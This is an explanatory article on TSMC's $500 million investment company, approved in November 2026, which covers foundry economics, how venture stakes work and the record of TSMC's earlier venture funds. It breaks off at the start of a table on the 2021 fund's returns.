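# TSMC's $500 million fund for the chip industry

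## What TSMC does, and why chipmakers buy stakes in other companies

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. On 10 November 2026, its board approved up to $500 million for a new investment company that will buy strategic stakes in the semiconductor industry. TSMC takes in about that much in a day, so it probably cares less about the return on the money than about how the stakes might help its main business. Other chipmakers, including Intel and Nvidia, have bought such stakes for years.

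When TSMC opened in 1987, most chip companies designed their own products and made them in their own factories. TSMC offered only manufacturing, which made it what the industry calls a foundry. Its customers are chip designers, known as "fabless" companies because they own no chip factories, or fabs. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC credits this model with the rise of the fabless industry. The claim is fair, since Nvidia became the leading seller of AI chips without building a fab. The model depends on TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers by selling chips under its own name.

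### One AI chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia spends years designing an AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs AI models. It pays its engineers, and it pays software companies such as Synopsys and Cadence for design tools. Many chip designers also pay a company such as Arm for ready-made blocks of circuitry.

Early on, the designer has to choose a foundry and a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 3-nanometre. Newer nodes give faster and more efficient chips but cost more to design for. The design follows the rules of that node at that foundry, so moving it elsewhere means redoing much of the work. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, repeated a customer's remark that choosing a foundry is unlike buying milk at 7-Eleven, where an unhappy shopper can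 try the next store. Wei said going from learning a technology to producing in volume takes about five years.

Tape-out is the handover of a finished design to the foundry. TSMC turns the design files into masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto silicon with light, and makes a first batch of chips. The designer pays for both, which at a new node costs millions of dollars before it sells any chips, and a serious fault means paying for much of it again. Although Nvidia can absorb that cost, for a startup it is one of its largest early expenses and often the reason it has to raise money.

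If the first chips work, the designer orders wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which TSMC builds many chips at once over several months. The designer pays TSMC, and TSMC pays its suppliers of machines, materials and software. The best known of these suppliers is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the circuits.

A processor is of little use for AI without fast memory next to it. In advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor and several stacks of memory into one unit. The chip's designer usually buys the memory from a company such as SK Hynix and pays TSMC to do the packaging. This step has become a bottleneck. Wei said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed packaging from competitors. This also serves TSMC's interests, since customers who can get packaging elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC.

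Server makers such as Foxconn build the packaged units into machines, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon buy them for their data centres. AI laboratories rent the computing power, and their users pay for the models. The money therefore passes through several companies before any of it reaches TSMC, which calls the cloud companies its "customers' customers". Custom chips, made for one company's own use, shorten the chain somewhat. Google, for instance, plans its own AI chips, and Broadcom has long done part of the design work and dealt with the foundry.

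TSMC has more orders than it can fill at every stage. On the July call, Wei was asked whether demand for TSMC's newest nodes exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. He said only that the gap was very big. TSMC therefore has to decide which customers get scarce production and when, a process called capacity allocation. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* described how even the largest customers worry about it.

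### TSMC's size in 2026

TSMC's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 adds up to $122.8 billion, slightly more than the $122.4 billion for all of 2025. First-quarter revenue was $35.90 billion, according to TSMC's April results release (TSMC, 2026), and second-quarter revenue was $40.20 billion, according to its July release (TSMC, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026).

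Profit has grown even faster. Third-quarter net income rose 68.7% from a year earlier to a record NT$763 billion (about $24 billion). Euronews' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) attributes this to demand for AI hardware. TSMC kept 51.1% of its revenue as net profit, according to figures in Chinese financial news site 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026).

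Much of the cash goes into factories. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, with 70% to 80% of it for advanced process technology and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing, mask-making and the like. The board releases the money in large blocks, including about $31.3 billion in May (TSMC, 2026) and $29.4 billion more in August (TSMC, 2026). The $500 million for the new investment company is less than 1% of the year's capital budget. TSMC held about $110 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so it could have made the investment company many times larger.

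TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. The research firm TrendForce put it at 69.9% of the world foundry market in 2025, with Samsung second at 7.2%, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC prefers a wider definition, "Foundry 2.0", which adds packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that make their own chips, but excludes memory. It estimates that this market was worth $305 billion in 2025, and its own revenue was about 40% of that. The narrower definition is more relevant to a startup that wants a leading-edge AI chip, though even the 69.9% figure probably understates how few alternatives there are.

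AI's share of TSMC's sales is hard to determine because the company counts AI servers together with PCs, tablets, game consoles and base stations as high-performance computing. That category brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year over five years. In July, Wei said only that the rate was now higher.

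TSMC made chips for 534 customers in 2025, and two of them, which it does not name, supplied more than a third of its revenue. "Client A" accounted for 19%, up from 12% in 2024, and Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies it as Nvidia. The identification is based on an interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was now TSMC's top customer, according to a Taiwan News article that user nl reposted on the SemiWiki forum. Apple's share fell from 22% to 17%, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Surpasses Apple as TSMC's Largest Revenue Contributor*.

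### Why an operating company buys minority stakes

In corporate venture capital, an operating company buys minority stakes in young companies, usually for business advantage as well as profit. Chipmakers also buy shares in established suppliers and customers. The reasons for both kinds of investment are much the same, and four are common.

One reason is to win future customers. A designer that tapes out its first chip at a foundry has strong reasons to stay there, so the best time to win its business is before it chooses a foundry. An investment helps the startup pay for the tape-out and connects its engineers with the foundry's early on. Much of TSMC's revenue comes from two companies, but Wei told analysts in July that customer concentration did not concern him, and pointed to the many new players in AI. His view is reasonable for now, because while orders exceed capacity, a new customer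 mostly competes with existing ones for the same wafers. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030. The case for backing startups is stronger for the years after that, when TSMC will have many more fabs to fill.

Chipmakers also buy stakes in their suppliers to secure supply. A machine maker may postpone or drop a promising project because it is expensive. A large customer can buy shares so that the work goes ahead, and may get early access to the result. Judging by the July call, TSMC needs such investments more in some areas than in others. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion plans, but Wei later mentioned a shortage of testing machines and said that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its tools.

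Chipmakers also invest to learn early where technology is going. A foundry must commit to factories years before it knows which chips will sell, and its customers' forecasts are unreliable. Wei said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", since every chief executive plans to win. Shareholders may see product plans that outsiders do not. At the same November meeting, TSMC's board approved stakes in the AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI. The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *台積電入手OpenAI特別股 利空還是利多？* that analysts saw such insight as the main purpose, and expected TSMC to learn how demand for computing will change and plan its capacity accordingly. The argument is plausible but easy to overrate, because TSMC already asks the cloud companies about their plans and checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and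 the racks, without owning a share in them. A small shareholder in a very large company may learn little more than what is in the published accounts.

Chipmakers also buy stakes for profit, which can be large. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC booked a gain of NT$63 billion (about $2 billion) from selling some of its shares in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, and revaluing others. The gain was four times the new investment company's whole budget and made up about 8% of TSMC's earnings per share that quarter. But Vanguard was an old and large holding. If TSMC invested the full $500 million and the stakes rose tenfold, which is very rare for a venture portfolio, the gain of $4.5 billion would still be less than a fifth of TSMC's profit for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

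An ordinary venture fund invests for that last reason. Its managers raise money from outside investors such as pension funds, charge a yearly fee and keep a share of the profits, commonly a fifth. The fund has a fixed life, often ten years, so the managers must eventually sell every stake and return the cash. A corporate investor uses its own money and has no such deadline. It can also offer things a financial investor cannot, such as engineering help, a large order or, in a foundry's case, a place in the production queue. But the parent company may lose interest in a startup when its own strategy changes or its profits fall, and the startup's other customers may dislike having a competitor among its shareholders.

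Buying a whole company costs far more than buying a minority stake, and the buyer takes on the company's staff and losses and often faces a long review by competition authorities. A foundry that bought a chip designer outright would also compete with its own customers in selling chips. A minority stake leaves the startup independent and free to take its next design to another foundry.

### How a stake works

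Suppose a startup has 9 million shares and agrees with an investor on a price of $20 each. The investor pays $20 million for 1 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares and is worth $200 million, including the new cash, and the investor owns 10%. Investors call the $200 million the post-money valuation and the $180 million the company was worth before the investment the pre-money valuation. Press reports often give a valuation without specifying which kind it is. If $200 million had been the pre-money valuation, the same $20 million would have bought 20/220 of the company, or 9.1%.

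Startups sell shares repeatedly, and each sale dilutes the earlier holders. If the company does well and sells 2.5 million new shares at $40, the total rises to 12.5 million, and the first investor's 1 million shares become 8% of the company. Those shares are worth $40 million, twice what they cost. If the company does badly and sells the new shares at $10, the investor still holds 8%, but the stake is worth $10 million. Dilution alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an investment went well. Many investors negotiate a right to buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. In the good case, staying at 10% would take another 250,000 shares, costing $10 million. Venture investors hold money back for later rounds partly to cover such purchases.

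An investor's return also depends on the kind of share. Founders and employees generally hold common shares, which carry a claim on whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Venture investors usually ask for preferred shares, which let them take their money out first if someone buys the company or it closes down. The holder can usually choose between getting the original investment back and converting to common shares. Suppose the investor who paid $20 million for 10% holds preferred shares, and the company has issued no more shares since. If a buyer pays $50 million for the company, the investor gets the full $20 million back, compared with $5 million from common shares. If the price is $400 million, the investor converts and gets $40 million. The two choices return the same amount at $200 million, the valuation at which the investor bought in, so the preference helps only if the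 company sells for less than that. Preferred shares normally turn into common shares when a company lists on a stock exchange.

A 10% stake gives little power, so investors bargain separately for influence. A board seat lets the investor appoint a director, who votes on budgets, new share issues and the choice of chief executive, and who has a legal duty to act in the startup's interest, not the investor's. An observer seat lets someone attend meetings and read most of the papers without a vote, and the board can ask the observer to leave during sensitive discussions. Corporate investors often settle for an observer seat or no seat at all. This caution makes sense for a foundry. A TSMC director on the board of an AI chip startup would hear its product plans and prices while TSMC was making chips for Nvidia, so the startup and Nvidia would each have reason to worry about what the other might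 learn through TSMC.

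## The investment company approved in November 2026

TSMC has published little about its new investment company and has not disclosed whether it will ask startups for board seats. Almost everything public comes from a board resolution of 10 November 2026 and an interview that a senior executive gave three days later. The board set a broad purpose and a limit on the money. The more specific ideas, including the search for another Nvidia, come from the executive, and the purpose stated in the resolution does not commit the company to them.

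### The board resolution

TSMC's shares trade in New York as well as Taipei, so it reports board decisions to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 6-K, which foreign companies use for news that matters to investors. Its filing gives the new company's purpose as "strategic investments in the semiconductor industry and related ecosystem", as quoted by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In* (2026). The filing contains no other description of that purpose, according to IO+'s *TSMC sets up $500 million fund to back the chip ecosystem* (2026).

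The terms "strategic" and "related ecosystem" exclude very little. "Strategic" implies only that TSMC expects some benefit besides profit. The "related ecosystem" could include design software, memory, packaging, servers or even an AI laboratory, although the board dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in separate resolutions that day.

The $500 million is a limit, and the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026) warned in *台積電重大宣布！Q3每股配息9元 再砸最多10億美元入股OpenAI、Anthropic* against treating the approved sums as money already invested. TSMC's managers still have to set up the company, pay in its capital and find stakes worth buying, and they may invest much less than the limit. TSMC did use almost all of its $500 million limit for Anthropic within nine days, but it already knew what it was buying and when.

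The resolution may also change who chooses individual investments. The board approved the purchases in Anthropic and OpenAI by name, each with its own ceiling and class of share, but for the investment company it approved a sum and a general purpose. Unless TSMC adds internal rules, whoever runs the investment company could buy dozens of small stakes without taking each one to the full board. That would suit startups, which often need an answer from an investor within weeks. The board approves capital budgets about once a quarter, in amounts thousands of times larger than a typical startup stake.

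On 11 November, IO+ put the investment company in its headline, while *台積電董事會決議 Q3 配息調升至 9 元新高* (林, 2026) covered it in one sentence, after the dividend and the two AI purchases.

### What Kevin Zhang said

Kevin Zhang, who runs TSMC's global sales and business development and is one of its deputy co-chief operating officers, spoke to foreign media in Japan on 13 November, according to Newtalk's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司！拆解護國神山兩路策略 押寶下一個「類輝達」* (2026). Nikkei Asia ran its interview as "TSMC seeks to back next chip titan with new investment arm". Zhang's role suggests that the investment company is meant more to secure future orders than to earn a better return on TSMC's spare cash, since the chief financial officer would be the more natural person to explain a plan aimed mainly at returns.

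According to Parekh, Zhang said in the interview that it was time to "formalize" TSMC's investing. Until now, TSMC has spread its stakes across venture funds, holding subsidiaries and one-off purchases. A dedicated company could have its own staff, budget and criteria, and founders would know whom to approach. It might also last longer than an informal effort, though a budget of "up to" $500 million doesn't commit TSMC to investing any minimum amount.

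Zhang wants to find startups that could become the next Nvidia or Broadcom. He told Nikkei that Nvidia was once a startup, and that TSMC wanted to back future companies like it as well as Nvidia itself. Nvidia sells its own chips, while Broadcom earns much of its AI revenue from custom chips for large companies. A startup could become a large buyer of wafers with either business model.

One such customer would be worth far more to TSMC than the shares. Nvidia probably brought TSMC about $23 billion of revenue in 2025. If the $500 million raised the chance of gaining another customer of that size by just over two percentage points, the expected revenue from one year would equal the investment.

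The weakness in this argument is that TSMC already has about 70% of the foundry market, so a startup good enough to become the next Nvidia would probably have its chips made by TSMC anyway. The investment brings in new business only if the startup would otherwise have gone to a competitor such as Samsung or Intel or, probably more often, would have run out of money before its first tape-out.

TSMC also has to pick the right startups. IO+ reports that, by TSMC's own count, it has supported close to 1,000 startup customers. If the next Nvidia were in a group that size and TSMC invested in 25 of the companies at random, it would have a 2.5% chance of picking it. TSMC should do better than chance because its engineers learn how a design performs before most investors do. But a startup might reasonably object if TSMC used confidential test results to decide which customers to invest in.

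Zhang also wants to invest in upstream suppliers, the companies that sell TSMC the machines, materials, software or designs it needs. Parekh describes this as new for TSMC, although TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012. Much of the money could go to suppliers, even though DIGITIMES's *張曉強：台積設5億美元基金挖掘下一個晶片大廠 押注AI基建正循環* (2026) introduced the project as a fund for semiconductor startups. Investing in suppliers may also be more urgent, because a chip startup that raises money now may not order wafers in volume for several years, whereas a supplier that expands now could help ease TSMC's current capacity shortage.

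Zhang did not rule out committing more money. AiSeek's *TSMC plans $500 million fund, extending investments to upstream partners* (2026) calls $500 million the fund's "initial size", which makes an increase sound planned. But the board approved that amount as a maximum, and a larger sum would presumably need another resolution.

The approval came the same week that Jensen Huang left Nvidia, but this was probably a coincidence. TSMC's board normally approves large sums in November, and it approved its earlier fund for startups, the 2021 emerging fund, at its November 2020 meeting. Parekh considers the timing significant and argues that TSMC was among the first to fill Huang's role as a financier of the AI industry. However, the sums are very different. Parekh notes that Nvidia planned to put about $10 billion into Anthropic alone, 20 times the new company's whole budget.

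### One company and two totals

TSMC's $500 million fund and the investment company its board approved are the same thing. Newtalk links Zhang's search for the next Nvidia directly to the approved investment subsidiary. *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026) lists three strategic investment plans from the meeting: Anthropic, OpenAI and the investment company. A separate fund would have been a fourth. Some summaries give the impression that TSMC is setting up both. AiSeek, for instance, describes a $500 million fund and then lists "semiconductor-related investment firms" among TSMC's other plans.

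Press totals also suggest that the $500 million fund is not a separate commitment. Parekh puts TSMC's commitments at up to $1.7 billion, including the 2021 emerging fund. A separate $500 million fund would have raised that figure to $2.2 billion.

| Commitment | Maximum | Part of the $1.5 billion total | Part of the $1.7 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investment company | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
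| Anthropic common shares | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI preferred shares | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 emerging fund | About $200 million | No | Yes |

The $1.5 billion total is the better measure of what TSMC decided in November, because the larger total includes a fund that the board approved six years earlier. Both totals include $1 billion for the two AI laboratories, so neither measures how much TSMC will spend on chip startups and suppliers.

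The investment company, the Anthropic purchase and the OpenAI purchase each have a ceiling of $500 million, although IO+ calls the two purchases "far larger single bets" than the investment company. The difference is that TSMC can put the full amount into one AI laboratory, while the investment company will presumably divide its money among many businesses.

### The sum beside TSMC's other spending

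On the day it approved the investment company, the board also approved a capital budget of $40.927 billion. The investment company's $500 million limit equals about 1.2% of that amount. EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) breaks the budget down. The largest part, $19.442 billion, is for equipment for advanced process technology. Another $10.807 billion is for property and leased assets, and $6.051 billion is for research and recurring needs in 2027. The smallest part, $4.626 billion, is for advanced packaging and for older and specialised processes.

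The comparison is reasonably fair because both figures are upper limits on TSMC's spending over several years. EconoTimes distinguishes such approvals from TSMC's planned capital spending within 2026. The board's four capital approvals this year total about $146.6 billion, and the investment company's budget is about 0.34% of that.

Parekh compares the full $1.7 billion with the same November budget and correctly calculates about 4%. But the $1.7 billion includes money from the 2021 emerging fund, while the budget is for future factories. The three new approvals alone come to about 3.7% of the budget.

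TSMC's board also raised the quarterly dividend from NT$7 to NT$9 a share, 黃 reported. With about 25.9 billion shares, TSMC will pay shareholders about $7.3 billion for the quarter. The increase accounts for about $1.6 billion of that, slightly more than the combined limits on all three investments.

The semiconductor veteran 吳金榮 told Newtalk that TSMC's net profit could approach $90 billion this year, so the $1 billion for the AI laboratories was not much of a burden. At that rate, TSMC would earn the investment company's $500 million budget in about two days.

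The new company is two and a half times the size of the 2021 emerging fund, but TSMC's revenue has grown faster. The earlier fund equaled about 0.35% of TSMC's 2021 revenue of $56.8 billion. TSMC expects revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, to around $176 billion, and $500 million is about 0.28% of that. IO+ calls the new company "a more ambitious approach". The plan to include suppliers supports that view, but the amount of money does not, at least relative to TSMC's revenue.

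### How far $500 million would go

The sums could still be large for a startup. The following figures are only illustrative, since TSMC has not published a plan for dividing the money.

If the company invests the full $500 million but reserves half of it for later funding rounds, it will have $250 million for first investments. That could fund 25 startups at $10 million each, stakes in five suppliers at $50 million each, or a mix of 15 startups and two suppliers at those same amounts.

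Whether $10 million buys a meaningful stake depends on the startup. In a company worth $200 million after the investment, it buys 5%. It might also cover much of the cost of a first tape-out, and some of the money would then return to TSMC as payment for masks and wafers. But some AI chip startups raise several hundred million dollars in one round. In a company worth $5 billion, $10 million buys 0.2%, and the founders would have little reason to give TSMC any influence in return. A fund of this size can therefore matter most to small startups, before anyone knows which will succeed.

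The $250 million reserve is probably enough, although successful startups could use it up quickly. Suppose TSMC owns 5% of a startup that sells $100 million of new shares at a valuation of $500 million, including the new cash. To keep its 5%, TSMC must buy 5% of the new shares, for $5 million. If the startup later raises $250 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, keeping 5% costs another $12.5 million. The two rounds together cost TSMC $17.5 million, compared with $10 million for the original stake. The reserve would cover this for 14 of the 25 startups, and many startups fail or stagnate before they reach such valuations. If more than 14 did this well, TSMC would have to choose between them or find more money, but that would be a minor problem given the success of its investments.

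Suppliers are harder to influence with this budget. A $50 million stake is 5% of a supplier worth $1 billion, but only 0.5% of one worth $10 billion. The largest machine makers are worth far more, and the entire $500 million would buy less than 1% of ASML. The size of TSMC's orders also gives it more influence over big suppliers than owning shares would. The investment company would be more useful to a small firm that has a promising material or machine but cannot afford to develop it or build a factory. For that firm, $50 million could determine whether the product reaches the market.

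Three supplier stakes of $50 million each would use $150 million of the first $250 million, leaving enough for only ten startups. This is one reason to expect smaller supplier stakes, or a request for more money, if Zhang is serious about both aims.

### What TSMC has not disclosed

The day after the meeting, IO+ reported that TSMC had not named any investment targets or explained how quickly it would spend the money. Zhang's remarks three days later made the aims clearer, but Parekh and Newtalk did not name any targets in their accounts. Venture funds often make their first investments over three to five years. If the new company spread $250 million over four years, it would invest $62.5 million a year, or about three hours of TSMC's current revenue. Investing that slowly would let it learn from early mistakes, while investing faster would let it help more of the startups that need money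 during the current AI boom, though probably at higher prices.

There is no public information on who will manage the company. TSMC could hire outside managers, as many investors do, or use its own staff. Outside managers might charge about 2% of the $500 million fund a year, or $100 million over ten years, enough for ten of the startup stakes in the illustration. TSMC's own staff would probably cost less and know more about chips. But if they reported to the sales organisation, a startup might worry that the people who saw its accounts would also help set its wafer prices. Zhang runs global sales, so TSMC will need to explain how it keeps investing separate from pricing.

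TSMC may want closer control of its investments, though the new fund's legal form is only weak evidence of this. TSMC's earlier fund, Emerging Fund L.P., is a limited partnership. Like an ordinary venture fund, such a partnership usually closes after a fixed term and leaves the choice of investments to its manager. The new fund is a company, which usually has no closing date and has directors whom its owner can replace. The change also fits Zhang's wish to make TSMC's investing more formal. However, the company could still place some of its money in partnerships that others manage. Newtalk calls it a subsidiary, which implies that TSMC will control it, but TSMC has not disclosed whether anyone else will own a share.

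TSMC also has not disclosed where the company will be registered. The choice affects its taxes and how much it must publish. Registering outside Taiwan would probably require approval from Taiwan's government, which reviews large investments abroad. Registering in the United States would bring the company closer to many chip startups, but as a TSMC subsidiary it would still count as foreign and be subject to American controls on foreign investment. The US government can review even a small foreign stake in a business with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, an observer seat or access to technical information.

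It is also unclear how large the stakes will be and what rights will come with them. Under the accounting rules that TSMC follows, an investor with 20% or more of the votes normally has to record its share of a company's profits and losses, so many corporate investors stay below that level. The rights may matter more than the percentage. TSMC could ask for preferred shares, a right to take part in later rounds or regular technical briefings. It could also ask a startup to use its factories for a certain number of years, or to tell it before accepting a takeover offer. These last two terms could weaken the startup's position with other foundries and put off potential buyers. TSMC has also not disclosed whether companies it invests in would get any preference when it allocates capacity.

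TSMC made its first large purchase after the meeting through an existing subsidiary, TSMC Partners, rather than the new company. It announced on 19 November that TSMC Partners had bought the Anthropic shares, according to 钛媒体's *台积电子公司斥资5亿美元认购Anthropic股票*. TSMC can therefore already make occasional purchases without the new company, which makes it more likely that the new company is meant to add a team and a standing budget.

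The accounts that Parekh and Newtalk published in the week after Zhang's interview mention no manager, registration or first investment, which is unsurprising so soon after the approval. The board approved Emerging Fund L.P. on 10 November 2020, exactly six years before the new resolution, and TSMC set it up in January 2021, according to TSMC's annual report for 2020. On a similar schedule, the new company would be set up in January 2027 and make its first investments later. TSMC's annual report for 2026, due in the spring, may be the first document to give the company's name and location.

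## TSMC's earlier venture funds and the startups they backed

TSMC has bought small stakes in chip startups for about 25 years, at first mainly through funds run by VentureTech Alliance, a venture capital firm in San Jose, and more recently through the 2021 emerging fund. By June 2026 that fund was worth more than twice what TSMC had put in, although most of the gain still in the fund came during a six-month boom in chip shares. The main VentureTech fund ended with no assets, without returning $66 million of TSMC's capital.

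### Two sets of funds, probably one manager

VentureTech dates from 2001. TechNode's *TSMC invests nearly 100 million into three US chip startups* (2023) calls it TSMC's venture capital arm, while Massinvestor's directory entry *VentureTech Alliance* says it invests independently of TSMC. Both descriptions are partly right. TSMC's *Subsidiary Information and Other Special Notes* shows that TSMC owned 98% of the firm's Fund II and Fund III in 2019, so nearly all of the money was TSMC's even if VentureTech's partners chose the startups. Another directory entry, Teaserclub's *VentureTech Alliance*, lists Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran TSMC's research and development for years, as a partner, so a founder would have had good reason to treat the firm as close to TSMC.

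The 2021 emerging fund is registered in the Cayman Islands, and TSMC owns 99.9% of it. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists no directors or president for the fund, which is normal for a partnership with an outside manager. VentureTech is the most likely manager because it was still joining new funding rounds in 2023, when Fund III was returning money to TSMC and the 2021 emerging fund was growing.

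Press reports put VentureTech at about $165 million and the 2021 emerging fund at about $200 million, but the two figures measure different things. TSMC's capital in Funds II and III came to $95.4 million at the end of 2022, so the $165 million is probably the total VentureTech managed across several funds. In November 2026, IO+ treated the $165 million as the size of a single fund and called the new investment company roughly three times as large. TSMC had liquidated Funds II and III in 2025.

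The $200 million is probably a maximum. TSMC had $98.6 million in the 2021 emerging fund at the end of 2025 and about $118 million by June 2026, so it had paid in about 60% of the total in more than five years. If TSMC funded the new investment company at the same proportional rate, it would have paid in about $300 million of the $500 million by mid-2032.

TSMC also owned an older fund, the InveStar Semiconductor Development Fund. *TSMC invests China VC fund* (Ando, 2010) reported that TSMC was putting $5 million into a fund for Chinese chip-design startups. This scattered history helps explain Kevin Zhang's wish to make the investing more formal.

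### What a startup pays for before its first sale

Suppose a startup with 60 engineers spends two and a half years designing an AI chip for a 5-nanometre process. The costs below are rough estimates, because vendors negotiate prices privately and prices vary widely with the design.

| Item | Rough cost | How a foundry can help without buying shares |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $45 million | Technical support that saves them time |
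| Design software | $8 million | Files that set the software up for its process |
| Licensed designs | $12 million | Cheap or free versions of the basic circuits |
| Shared test run | $1 million | A discounted place |
| Full tape-out | $15 million | Lower prices, or payment in instalments |
| Packaging and testing | $4 million | Help with the first units |
| Total | $85 million | |

The largest cost is engineers, at about $300,000 a year each, including benefits and equipment. They use the design software to lay out the circuits and, for much of the project, to look for mistakes. The licensed designs include processor cores and the circuits that connect the chip to its memory. Some suppliers offer small companies easier terms at this stage. Arm, for example, lets young startups work with many of its designs before they pay a licence fee.

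In a shared test run, such as TSMC's CyberShuttle, the foundry puts several customers' designs on one set of masks and splits the cost between them. A startup gets enough chips to test its riskiest circuits but not enough to sell. In a full tape-out, it gets its own masks and the first wafers of the finished product. The masks might cost only $1 million or $2 million on an older node, such as 28-nanometre, which is one reason many startups avoid the newest nodes.

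The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated a much higher cost of about $540 million for designing a 5-nanometre chip. That figure is for a large, complex chip and includes a lot of software, so it is a better guide to Nvidia's costs than to those of a startup making its first product.

In this example, the foundry charges the startup for the test run and the tape-out, about 19% of the budget. If TSMC halved both prices, the startup would save $8 million. Massinvestor puts VentureTech's typical first investment at $1 million to $3 million, or between 1% and 4% of the budget. A discount costs TSMC nothing until the startup reaches a test run, and many weak companies will have failed by then. But the startup has to pay its engineers years before the tape-out. An investment can help cover their salaries, and it gives TSMC a share of the profit if the startup succeeds.

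Most of TSMC's startup customers have apparently managed without its money. TSMC says on its website that it has helped more than 1,500 startups, while IO+ reported nearly 1,000. Teaserclub lists 60 transactions for VentureTech, some of which were probably repeat investments in the same company, so VentureTech has backed perhaps 4% of the 1,500 at most. TSMC describes its help to startups mainly as access to its process technology and manufacturing capacity. Capacity was so short in 2026 that a small reserved supply of wafers could be worth more to a startup than a $2 million investment.

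Chip startups could also raise money more easily elsewhere for part of this period. Venture funding for chip companies more than doubled from 2021 to 2022, according to TSMC's *Enabling Startups to Unleash New Semiconductor Innovation*. A good startup could raise its $85 million from ordinary investors and still use TSMC.

### What happened to the startups

The clearest success is Astera Labs, which makes chips that move data between the processors and memory in AI servers. At the end of 2020, Growth Fund, a subsidiary of Fund III, held 127,000 Astera shares, which TSMC valued at $250,000. Two years later it held 637,000 shares, valued at $4.1 million. The share count rose almost exactly fivefold, which suggests a stock split rather than a new purchase. If so, the stake became nearly 17 times as valuable in two years. The 2021 emerging fund held another 1.49 million Astera shares, worth $9.7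 million. Astera listed on Nasdaq in March 2024, and its shares rose sharply. TSMC also makes Astera's chips, so it gained a growing customer as well as a profit on the investment.

The value of Growth Fund's stake in CNEX Labs, which designed controller chips for data storage, fell by about two thirds, from $479,000 at the end of 2020 to $166,000 at the end of 2022. The loss was trivial, and a venture portfolio should work this way, with small losses on the failures and an occasional large gain like the one on Astera.

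Kinara, which designed AI chips for cameras and other devices, had a more ordinary outcome. The 2021 emerging fund owned about 2% of it at the end of 2022, a stake that TSMC valued at $3 million. The Dutch chipmaker NXP bought Kinara in 2025 for $307 million in cash. An undiluted 2% would have brought the fund about $6 million, so it may have doubled its money. But Kinara is now part of an established TSMC customer and will not grow into a large independent one like Nvidia. Large companies buy many good chip startups because they can use the engineers and technology immediately and already have the salespeople.

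The three investments that TechNode reported in 2023 were much smaller than its headline implied. VentureTech had joined funding rounds of $13 million at SiMa.ai, $25 million at Ayar Labs and $64 million at Ethernovia, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley AI chip startup SiMa.ai hooks key investors* (2023). Those rounds total $102 million, which is presumably the source of the "nearly 100 million" that TechNode credited to TSMC, but that money came from all the investors together. If VentureTech made first investments of its usual size, it would have supplied between $3 million and $9 million of the total.

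Ayar Labs uses light instead of electrical signals to carry data between chips, which is faster and uses less power. A later round brought its total funding to $370 million and its valuation above $1 billion, as TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Alliance* reported. AMD, Intel and Nvidia took part. The existing investors included VentureTech and GlobalFoundries, a competing foundry that had made chips for Ayar, so VentureTech's stake did not tie the company to TSMC. Ayar has since announced products that use TSMC's optical packaging technology. It would probably have done so without VentureTech's investment, because TSMC makes most of the AI processors that Ayar wants to connect.

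SiMa.ai makes chips that run AI inside machines such as robots and drones. TSMC was already making SiMa.ai's first chip when VentureTech invested, so the investment cannot have won that order. At most, it helped TSMC keep the customer for the next chip. Ethernovia makes networking chips for cars and has raised $154 million, according to Clera's *VentureTech Alliance*. Neither company has gone public or been acquired, and funding rounds show only what investors were willing to pay.

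A TSMC venture fund, probably InveStar, likely bought shares in Monolithic Power Systems, whose chips regulate the electricity supply to AI processors, before the company listed on Nasdaq in 2004, and still held some of them in 2008. The industry veteran 吳金榮 told Newtalk that TSMC acquired the stake in 2008 through a venture fund, and cited it as an example of finding future customers early. But Monolithic Power was already publicly traded by then, so anyone could have bought its shares.

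Monolithic Power's quarterly revenue reached a record $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 63% from a year earlier. TSMC cannot have made much from that growth as a shareholder. Apart from its stake in the foundry Vanguard, TSMC's holdings in listed companies were worth only about $78 million in total in June 2026, and Monolithic Power is worth tens of billions. The business relationship lasted longer, and Newtalk reports that Monolithic Power developed chips with Vanguard. If TSMC was investing in a future customer, the AI boom that made the investment look clever came almost two decades later.

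### Were the returns "exceptional"?

Zhang called the 2021 emerging fund's returns "exceptional", according to Parekh. TSMC's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 and its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) allow a rough check. The fund grew as follows, in dollars converted at the exchange rate on each date.

| Date | TSMC's capital in the fund | Value of the fund | Value for each dollar put in |
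|---|---|---|---|
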